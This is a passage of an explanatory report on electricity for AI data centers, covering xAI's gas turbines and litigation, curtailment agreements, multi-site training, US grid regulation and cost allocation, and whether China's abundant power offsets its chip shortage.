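Meanwhile, xAI applied for permits for a permanent plant. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines on 10 March 2026, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. An xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week earlier (Wittenberg 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The plant should be ready early in 2027, according to court documents cited by DeSoto County News. It is probably the 1.2 GW plant that SpaceXAI is building.

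Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that a state order of 30 July set retirement dates for the trailer-mounted turbines but allowed 13 to run past the 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. The exemption partly depended on the argument that the turbines were temporary, which the extensions weaken.

The Justice Department, the Defense Department's chief AI officer and Mississippi's governor asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines. xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The district court denied the Justice Department's request to dismiss on 19 October and xAI's on 30 October. Judge Debra Brown held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the rules that apply in Mississippi, and that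 the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The penalties are unlikely to deter xAI. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or at most about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation for a full year. Leaving 495 MW of data center idle for a year would waste about $2.6 billion at Abilene's cost per gigawatt. A court order to switch the turbines off would hurt xAI more than a fine, but it may come too late to matter because the permanent plant is only months away. By then the turbines will have given xAI about a year and a half of power it might otherwise have had to wait for.

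It is less clear whether other companies can copy xAI. The ruling makes it riskier to rely on a state's exemption for trailer-mounted turbines, and Earthjustice says the federal Environmental Protection Agency has also ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Developers elsewhere will probably have to get a permit first, so they will save less time than they hoped.

### Accepting cuts in return for an earlier connection

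Grid planners normally assume that a new customer will draw its full power at the busiest hour of the year. If the lines or power plants could not supply that much, the customer waits for upgrades, even if there is plenty of capacity for the rest of the year. A flexible customer agrees to curtailment, meaning it uses less grid electricity during the few hours when capacity is short. It can pause some computing, move work to another site, or switch to its own generators and batteries. The utility may then connect it before the upgrades are finished, or without some of them.

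The estimate that Epoch AI uses for the potential of this approach in the United States, 76 GW, comes from Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a study from Duke University. The calculation had four steps:

1. The researchers collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional grid operators, which together serve 95% of US peak demand.
2. They took each region's highest summer and winter demand as the most that its grid can supply in those seasons.
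3. They added a constant new load to every hour, and counted any demand above the maximum as electricity that the new customers would have to give up.
4. They increased the new load until those cuts averaged 0.25% of what the new customers could use in a year, then repeated this for higher limits.

Suppose a region's record demand is 100 GW and data centers add 4 GW. The data centers can run at full power whenever other customers use 96 GW or less. If the others use 97 GW, the data centers must cut their use from 4 GW to 3 GW. Such hours are rare, since average use across the 22 regions was only 53% of the maximum.

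| Average yearly cut | New load the grid could take (GW) | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 |

New customers keep at least half of their power in 88% of the hours when it is cut. At the 0.25% limit, a cut lasts 1.7 hours on average, and the cuts add up to the equivalent of 22 hours of full shutdown a year. For a 1 GW site, that wastes about $13 million of the $5.2 billion annual cost of the buildings and chips, while connecting one week sooner is worth $100 million.

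But the study measures whether there are enough power plants, not whether the lines can carry the electricity to a given site. Norris and colleagues say it cannot accurately estimate how much load the grid could add, since a large new customer could overload local lines even when the region has power to spare. The results are also averages over nine years, and a year with a severe heat wave would bring more cuts. On the other hand, the study ignores the reserves that grids hold above their record demand, so some regions could take more load than it suggests.

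The headroom also isn't always where developers want to build. In PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, the study finds room for about 13 GW at the 0.25% limit and 24 GW at 1%. PJM expects data centers and other large loads to add 30 to 34 GW by the early 2030s, according to *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid* (St. John, 2026). Flexibility would delay the need for new plants there but not remove it.

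AI companies also have less reason than other industries to cut their power use for money. Norris and colleagues mention a Bitcoin mining company in Texas that reduced its load by up to 95% at times and in one month earned more from those cuts than from mining. Such cuts can be profitable for miners because their electricity is expensive compared with what their machines earn. AI chips are so expensive that no ordinary payment would make it worthwhile to leave them idle, so AI companies want an earlier grid connection in exchange for cutting their use.

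### Google's agreements

Google has gone furthest in putting this into contracts. In *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Terrell (2026) announced in March that Google had agreed to make 1 GW of its US data center demand flexible through agreements with Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy in Michigan. When a utility needs to reduce demand, Google limits or postpones some of its machine learning work. In return, Terrell says, the agreements help new data centers connect sooner.

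One gigawatt is just over 1% of the 76 GW in the Duke estimate, so the contracts show that utilities will sign such deals, but not that the approach works at the scale Epoch AI assumes. Google does not disclose the exact terms, according to E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*, so outsiders can't judge how much time the company saves or how deep the cuts go. Tyler Norris, the Duke study's lead author, now works at Google, according to the same article. Terrell concedes that a data center can be only so flexible and that the option will exist only in certain places.

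Google is also paying other people to use less power. In June 2026 it agreed to fund 100 MW of reductions in PJM through Voltus, a Californian company, and in October the two raised the target to more than 1 GW (Howland 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*). Voltus signs up thousands of homes and businesses and uses software to lower their consumption when the grid is under strain. This is called a virtual power plant because it helps the grid much as another generator would. Google's head of data center energy said that paying other customers is often faster and cheaper than making its own sites flexible (Lutz 2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*). This makes sense because an hour of a home's air conditioning is worth much less than an hour of a GPU's time. The 1 GW is still a target, and Voltus must find the customers to meet it.

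*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that data center companies and utilities were both willing to make such deals but had no common operating guidelines. They therefore have to negotiate each agreement separately, which favours companies with experienced energy teams. Flexibility also suits companies with many sites, because they can send work elsewhere when one region is short of power. The Duke study finds that 92% of the cuts would fall in winter in California and 92% would fall in summer at Arizona's largest utility, so a company with sites in both states would rarely face cuts in both at once.

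### Splitting a training run between distant sites

A developer that cannot find 5 GW in one place may find 500 MW in each of ten places. Splitting training across sites is difficult, though, because the chips must communicate constantly.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, a list of how to change every parameter so that the model would do slightly better. The simplest way to train across several sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites must combine their gradients and apply the same changes before the next step, or their copies would no longer match. Each link between sites therefore has to carry roughly one number per parameter in each direction at every step.

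Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, determines whether this is practical. Distance matters less because light in a fibre-optic cable covers 1,000 kilometres in 5 milliseconds.

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical 10 GW training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of cable would connect the sites (the summary mentions only a dozen). The run would last about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, far more than any model whose size is public.

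Sites that train a model together must combine their gradients at every step. Epoch AI estimates that a batch of about 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) is the largest that still makes good use of the compute. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens then takes about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites must combine their gradients in under a quarter of a second each time.

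At 16 bits per parameter, each gradient contains about 1.15 petabits (million billion bits). A link that carries 6 petabits per second sends it in 0.19 seconds, and the trip around the ring adds 0.024 seconds, for a total of just under 0.22 seconds. That link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 32 hours per step.

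The network would still cost little compared with the rest of a 10 GW project. Epoch AI estimates its cost at $410 million, with $290 million for cable and installation and $120 million for switches. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the servers would cost another $150 billion or more.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolates from experiments on much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used at most 63 million tokens per batch. If the 10 GW run had to use batches that small, the sites would need to communicate every 0.27 seconds, and communication could take almost as long as the computing. The developer could buy more bandwidth or have the sites communicate while computing, but the delay around the ring would still be almost a tenth of each step. However, Epoch AI deliberately chose the hardest case.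 A real project would use much of its compute for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and these are easier to spread across sites.

Epoch AI concludes that splitting a training run across sites is feasible but that companies will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Links between sites add points of failure, and laying cable across several states requires many permits. A single site can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Smaller sites become attractive when a large one is unavailable. Connection requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, and even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI expects companies to use a single site for runs up to about a gigawatt and, for runs above 10 GW, a network of sites that each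 draw from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

Companies have already trained models across more than one site, though usually over short distances. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring buildings. SemiAnalysis reports that Google's largest AI campuses cluster in Ohio and around the Iowa-Nebraska border. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model that one company trained across many sites. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has described plans for a network to connect its AI data centers in different regions for large training runs.

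Research in 2026 has gone into training methods that need less communication between sites. In one family of methods, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If the sites did this every hundred steps, Epoch AI's example would need links of about 60 terabits per second, less than a third of what MAREA carries. The sites' copies of the model diverge between updates, so the model may learn a little less from the same compute. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that its version can combine different generations of chips in one run, and that in experiments the resulting models matched those trained on a single type. Developers could use older chips at existing sites, where power is already available, instead of waiting for a new site.

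Such methods might let many small owners pool their chips over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that this is technically possible at frontier scale and that the largest such projects are growing about 20-fold a year, but concludes that they are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade.

### Who gains

All four routes favour companies that are already large. On-site generation for a 1 GW site costs billions of dollars before any chips are running. A power purchase agreement needs a buyer the seller trusts to pay for 20 years. Splitting a training run requires several data centers, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only about a dozen companies own enough capacity to train a frontier model, even across multiple locations.

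A smaller company can partly make up for its size by acting early. xAI is much younger than Google or Microsoft, but it had turbines on site in 2025 and a permit for a permanent plant by March 2026. A competitor that orders the same equipment now joins a longer queue and faces a court ruling that xAI did not have to consider. The first company to claim land near a pipeline or an underused substation also has an advantage.

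Developers without these advantages can rent data center capacity, as Anthropic does from Amazon and OpenAI from Oracle. Renting gets them power sooner, but the owner controls the grid connection, the generators and the schedule. If a utility refuses to supply Google or Amazon, the company usually faces some extra cost and a few months' delay. A smaller developer may have to rent from one of those companies, which are often its competitors.

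## Who decides whether a data center gets power in the United States?

The decision is split among several authorities. A developer needs a local government's permission to build, a utility's agreement to supply the site and, usually, a state commission's approval of the terms. The federal government regulates transmission lines but has no general power to make a county or a utility accept a data center. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to speed up connections, but states and localities still make most of the decisions that can stop a project.

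### The division of authority

The five-member Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, meaning power that the buyer resells. Companies that run transmission lines must file a tariff, which lists their prices and terms. FERC can order changes to a tariff that it finds unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory.

States regulate sales to final customers, including data centers. FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid companies study a large customer's effect on the transmission system in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). It left the states to decide the terms of retail sales, who may sell to retail customers, and the siting and construction of the data center. FERC has never claimed authority over retail customers' connections themselves, according to the Washington Examiner's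 *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

Regional grid operators run the transmission system and power markets but do not own the lines. FERC regulates six of them, including PJM in the mid-Atlantic, MISO in the Midwest and SPP on the Great Plains. Most of Texas has a separate grid that the state regulates. Much of the Southeast and West has no regional operator, and utilities there run their own systems.

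### A 500 MW request, step by step

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a new site in PJM's territory. Some of these steps can overlap.

1. **Zoning.** The developer secures land and asks the county or township for permission to build. The local board can refuse, set conditions on noise or water use, or pass a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects.
2. **The utility's study.** The developer applies to the utility that owns the local lines. Its engineers check whether 500 MW would overload equipment or disturb the voltage. FERC thinks this should take 60 to 90 days, but PJM's tariff has no study rules for large loads, so each utility follows its own.
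3. **The regional check.** PJM tests whether the utility's planned upgrades would harm the wider grid. If several big sites together strain the regional lines, PJM plans a larger project, which can add years.
4. **Construction.** The utility builds the substation and lines. It may need state approval for a route, and it has to wait for transformers.
5. **The contract.** The state commission approves a special contract or applies a standard rate for large customers. It can require deposits and minimum payments.
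6. **Generation.** PJM buys promises of future generating capacity for the whole region in auctions. If it cannot buy enough, prices rise and the risk of blackouts grows, but PJM has no clear right to turn the new customer away.

FERC never votes on the site. It sets the rules for the studies and for dividing the cost of transmission.

Zoning boards have the most direct power to refuse a data center. Utilities usually have a duty to serve customers in their territory, but they can be slow or propose expensive terms. In August 2026, Utility Dive reported that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood had accused ComEd, the Chicago area's utility, of using its monopoly to kill an Illinois data center.

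PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for abuse of market power, filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM can reject large loads. FERC denied the complaint and said it was already considering the same issues in other cases, according to RTO Insider.

### FERC's orders of June 2026

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. The proposal called for standard procedures and agreements, and for studying data centers together with the power plants that would serve them. PJM (2025) warned that a uniform process would bring its own costs and delays, and said the process must include the utilities because they own the equipment and know it best.

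On 18 June 2026, FERC issued a separate order to each of the six regional grid operators instead of the single national rule the Energy Department wanted (Goldberg, 2026, *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*). It preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable, and gave PJM and its utilities 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it.

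FERC listed five areas for reform:

- how operators receive and study requests from large loads
- who bears the cost of transmission upgrades, and how openly operators report it
- data centers that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for customers that can reduce their use
- power plants built close to a large load to serve it

The order for PJM suggests defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW at one site that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Operators also had 30 days to report how they would find enough generation.

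Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders changed no tariff and prescribed no rules. Howland's (2026) *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* reports that Commissioner David LaCerte warned, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty", that FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators did not act. FERC also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing agreements, so developers that signed early keep their advantage.

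### PJM's curtailment plan

PJM's capacity auction for the year from June 2027 secured 6.6 GW less than PJM needed for reliability, according to FERC (2026). In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction offering new power plants a guaranteed price for 15 years. They wanted utilities with new data centers to pay, unless the data centers had found their own capacity or agreed to be curtailed. PJM did not help draft the request and did not have to follow it, according to Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group.

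PJM nevertheless proposed an emergency auction and a curtailment plan, and both ran into trouble at FERC. PJM had planned to start taking offers for the auction on 30 September, but postponed it after FERC approved only part of the design because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

Under the curtailment plan, new data centers above 50 MW could connect without bringing new generation, but PJM would cut their power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, FERC objected that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. States regulate retail service, and data centers are retail customers. The discrimination objection applies because, for example, the plan would have cut power to a new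 60 MW data center before an identical one that had connected earlier.

FERC let PJM change how it tracks large users but left curtailment largely to the states, according to *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026). PJM's grid covers all or part of 13 states, so a company could face different curtailment rules in neighboring states while drawing on the same power plants.

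FERC had accepted a related arrangement from SPP four months earlier. SPP's service, which can last up to seven years, lets large loads connect before enough generation or transmission is ready, on condition that SPP can interrupt them. Customers choose this service, whereas PJM would have imposed curtailment on anyone without matching generation. That difference probably helps explain the two outcomes.

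The shortage may also be smaller than PJM thought. Analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW in the emergency auction, down from an initial target of 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A cut of up to 91% in a few weeks suggests that many of the expected data centers were speculative. In October, the Energy Department had asked for better tracking of delayed and cancelled projects so that the customers responsible for new power plants would pay for them (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

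### The November filings

FERC allowed operators to request a pause of up to 90 days, and they filed their reforms on 16 November. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) counts filings from five of the six operators.

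A year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a load, but PJM's review would also cover power plants, which have often waited years. A developer that brings its own plant might therefore save time, while one that only needs a grid connection might wait longer.

According to Climate Solutions Law (2026), MISO said in July that it would file a fast track for power plants that sit beside a large load and send no power to the wider grid, followed by a process for studying loads and their power plants at the same time. SPP already has a fast process for plants within two substations of the load they serve. Both operators' approaches favour data centers that come with their own generation.

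### Reliability rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes technical standards for the grid, which become binding, with fines for violations, once FERC approves them. In July 2026 FERC set deadlines for standards covering data centers (Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'*). The rules for computing loads proposed in late 2026 will also need FERC's approval before they are binding.

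Regulators worry about sudden changes in demand. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused data centers using about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power almost at once, and grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far.

SPP's tariff shows what strict rules might look like. SPP can disconnect a large load remotely, and the customer must supply live data and keep running through minor faults. The load also cannot rise or fall by more than 20 MW a minute unless SPP directs otherwise, so a 500 MW site would need at least 25 minutes to reach full power. During training, server load would swing much faster than that, so the owner would have to smooth out the swings on site.

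### What the White House can do

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 MW and to open federal land to them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Building on federal land may let a developer avoid a hostile zoning board, but the site still needs power from a utility or its own plant.

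In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power generation their new data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. The pledge carries no penalties. It will affect household bills only where a utility contract or state rule makes it binding.

| Measure | Whom it binds in early December 2026 |
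|---|---|
| Executive order on permits and land | Federal agencies, but not states, utilities or counties |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Nobody |
| White House and governors' request to PJM | Nobody |
| FERC's June orders | Grid operators, which had to respond |
| November filings | Nobody until FERC accepts them |
| SPP's large-load rules | Utilities and others that buy transmission service for large loads in SPP |
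| State rates for large loads | Utilities and their large customers in that state |

None of these federal measures makes access to electricity conditional on AI safety. FERC's five areas concern cost, reliability and speed, and a site's obligations do not depend on what its computers are used for.

### Who pays

Data centers can raise other customers' bills through the price of transmission or generation. Companies argue that a large new customer lowers bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Consumer advocates answer that utilities build expensive equipment for data centers and spread the cost over all customers. An example with invented but plausible figures shows that either can be right.

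Suppose a utility's customers use 20 GW at peak and pay $2 billion a year for transmission, in proportion to their peak use. A 500 MW data center joins, and the upgrades for it cost $300 million, or $36 million a year at an annual charge of 12%. The data center pays its share of the new $2.036 billion total, about $50 million a year, so the other customers save $14 million a year. If the upgrades cost $600 million, the other customers pay $21 million a year more than before. They break even at about $420 million. If the data center never opens, the other customers pay for all of the upgrades.

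Buckeye Power, an Ohio electric cooperative, gave FERC a real figure close to the higher case. It said that about 10 GW of demand growth in Virginia, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM, or about $600 million for every 500 MW. Buckeye buys transmission service, so it has an interest in showing that costs are high, and some of those lines would also serve other customers.

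Generation has probably had a larger effect on bills in PJM. Its market monitor attributed about $23 billion, nearly half the cost of three capacity auctions, to existing and expected data centers. All customers share this cost because the auction sets prices for old and new plants alike. But a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Both findings can be true because growth in demand lowers average costs while the grid has spare capacity but raises prices when generating capacity is short, as it has been in PJM since then.

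State commissions have tried to protect other customers by setting special rates for large users. In 2025 Ohio's commission required new data centers above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use none, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio's list of proposed projects then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Virginia approved a similar rate for Dominion Energy's largest customers, with 14-year contracts starting in 2027.

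Small utilities and cooperatives, which buy transmission at wholesale, told FERC that minimum payments under these state rates may not lower the wholesale rate. FERC therefore asked PJM for a standard agreement under which payments for a data center's upgrades would count toward the utility's transmission costs. Consumer advocates from five states said this was not enough because FERC had not settled who pays for the upgrades (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

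Utilities want long contracts and deposits. Data center companies mostly accept paying for what they use, but they want predictable terms and quick answers. In Wisconsin, however, Microsoft complained to FERC that proposed data center agreements fail to protect other ratepayers.

### Local resistance and the midterms

Residents object to noise, water use, lost farmland and higher bills, and local boards can act on these complaints faster than a state or federal agency. But developers can sometimes get a refusal reversed. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for what is now a 1.4 GW Stargate site. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Small townships have little money for a long lawsuit with the developer of a multibillion-dollar project, and Saline settled within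 weeks and let the project proceed. The state commission approved the power contracts in December.

Lawsuits against moratoria raise similar questions about whether state law allows a pause and whether the locality is using it to write new rules or to keep data centers out permanently. A moratorium can drive a project away even if a court later strikes it down, because a developer that needs power by 2028 may go elsewhere in the meantime.

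Electricity bills have also become an election issue. In November 2025, Georgia voters elected two Democrats to the state's utility commission after a campaign about rising bills. A year later, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on electricity bills blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The new Congress could change how authority is divided between FERC and the states, but only if President Trump signs the legislation or Congress overrides his veto.

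### The effect on training sites

FERC's reforms will have little effect on the next few record-setting sites. Projects due in 2028 already have agreements or are well advanced, and FERC told PJM to protect existing deals. The November filings matter more for sites that would open around 2029 or later.

The reforms also don't cover many of the places where companies train frontier models. Of the five largest known sites in late November, only New Carlisle and Prometheus are in the territory of a regional operator that received a June order. Colossus 2 is served by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. Fairwater Atlanta is in Georgia, which has no regional operator, and Stargate Abilene is in Texas. Texas also accounts for about 4.4 GW of the more than 9 GW planned across Stargate's seven original sites.

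This pattern will probably continue. A developer in Texas or Georgia deals mainly with one state's rules, while a developer in PJM must wait for FERC, PJM, a state commission and a utility to agree on terms that may change during construction. Companies will keep building in PJM because it has dense fiber networks and many existing data centers, but a developer choosing a site for a gigawatt training run has good reason to prefer a state with a willing utility and a gas pipeline.

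## Does China's abundant electricity make up for its shortage of advanced chips?

China's abundant electricity has not so far made up for its shortage of advanced chips. Its grid could run far more AI chips than the country has, even chips that need more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same work, but more electricity adds no computing capacity once every chip is running. The answer could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories can make advanced chips in large numbers while US developers are still waiting for power.

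### The two power systems

China has been adding generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States, where developers are waiting for utilities and regulators to agree. China had 3,890 GW installed at the end of 2025, up 16.1% in a year, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). It added 543 GW that year, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*. The table compares China's official figures with rounded US government statistics.

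| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, end of 2025 | 3,890 GW | about 1,300 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | about 50 GW |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | over 10,000 TWh | about 4,400 TWh |
| Capacity other than wind and solar, end of 2025 | about 2,050 GW | about 900 GW |
| Highest demand in 2025 | about 1,500 GW | about 760 GW |

China built more than half of the 600 GW of solar power that the IEA counted worldwide in 2025, and about three-quarters of the 160 GW of wind.

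Those totals overstate how much a data center could use. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22% of its electricity, according to Xinhua (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of other plants. On that basis, the 434 GW of wind and solar that China added in 2025 will generate about as much in a year as 145 GW of coal, gas, hydro and nuclear plants.

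A training run also needs power at night and on still days. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) cites more than 213 GW of grid storage in China in 2025. Most storage runs for a few hours, so it can supply solar power in the evening but can't cover a windless week.

Even without wind and solar, China added about 110 GW of generating capacity in 2025. That is more than the 100 GW that Epoch AI used as its harshest test of what US data centers might need by 2030.

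The last two rows of the table give a rough measure of spare capacity. Excluding wind and solar, China had about 550 GW more capacity than its peak demand, a margin of 37%. The US margin was about 140 GW, or 18%. Neither country could use its whole margin, because some plants are always under repair and dry years cut hydropower. China also keeps many coal plants as backup for its wind and solar farms. But 550 GW is 18 times the power that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need.

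The slack has probably grown since. By the end of October 2026 China had 4,160 GW of capacity, up 10.9% in a year, but its plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months, 214 hours (8.2%) fewer than a year earlier (Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026)). Together, these changes imply that generation rose by just 1.8%, which matches the official figure for large producers. Running hours fell partly because China added solar farms, which run less than other plants, and partly because demand grew weakly. Construction has also slowed. China added about 130 GW of solar in those ten months, against 315 GW in all of 2025, although developers there usually finish many projects in December.

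### Moving the computing to the power

Much of China's wind, sunshine and coal is in the north and west, while most of its people and companies are near the east coast. Idle power plants in Gansu, in the northwest, can help a data center in Shanghai only if the transmission lines between them have spare capacity.

Moving data is cheaper than moving electricity, so in 2022 the government launched a programme called East Data, West Computing, which named eight hubs for new data centers. Some are near the big eastern cities, for work that needs a quick response. Others are in provinces with cheap power, such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, and suit AI training. Huawei's data center at Horinger is in the Inner Mongolian hub.

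The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers, but only if the centers used domestic chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained that Chinese chips raised their power costs.

### How much of the world's compute each country has

The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China about 15%. In *Why America Wins*, the group expected these shares to hold through 2027. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

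Both figures predate most of today's largest known sites. The top five in late November 2026 were all American, which suggests that the US share has not fallen much, but the largest sites are weak evidence about the total.

Counts of known clusters can also miss chips that reached China illegally. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. At about a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that would be roughly as much compute as Colossus 2. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships to and China lists the country of manufacture, so the gap shows that servers travel through other countries. The trade category includes ordinary servers, so the gap does not show that these servers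 contain restricted chips. But servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and SemiAnalysis says only AI servers cost that much.

A country with less compute could still keep up by putting most of it into one project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute in a national effort, while the leading US company has 15 to 20%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google alone has about a quarter, so concentrating its compute would now close less of the gap for China than the scenario assumed.

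### A Huawei system and an Nvidia system

In April 2025 SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The Huawei system was faster overall but drew almost four times as much power. The lower half of the table applies the figures to a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about ten times a typical recent frontier run. As in the earlier example of a 1 GW site, the run lasts 100 days and the chips achieve 40% of their top speed.

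| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed, 16-bit (FLOP per second) | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| FLOP per second for each watt | 0.54 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
| **For a run of 10^27 FLOP** | | |
| Systems | 965 | 1,608 |
| Chips | 370,000 | 116,000 |
| Power | 539 MW | 233 MW |
| Electricity | 1.29 TWh | 0.56 TWh |

The developer needs enough systems to reach a combined top speed of 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP per second, whoever makes them. That figure is 10^27 FLOP divided by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, and then by 0.4.

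The Huawei system needs 2.3 times as much electricity for the same run. The actual ratio may be higher, because synchronizing 370,000 weaker chips is harder than synchronizing 116,000 stronger ones, and the Huawei cluster might not reach 40%. The comparison is also a year and a half old, so the ratio for current systems could differ.

China can easily supply the extra 306 MW, which is about as much non-wind, non-solar capacity as it added every day in 2025. The additional 0.73 TWh would cost about $60 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, a small fraction of the billions of dollars that the chips cost. With a provincial subsidy that halves its power price, the Huawei run's electricity bill would be only about 15% higher than the Nvidia run's.

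### Why more power stops helping

A data center's computing speed is the lower of two limits. The chip limit is the number of chips times the speed of each. The power limit is the power supply times the FLOP per second that the chips perform per watt. China's electricity surplus raises only the power limit, which is already the higher of the two.

Horinger has about 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute, 7% as much as Colossus 2, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take it about 280 days. Doubling its electricity supply would not shorten the run. To finish in 100 days, Huawei would have to install about 240,000 more Ascend 910C chips.

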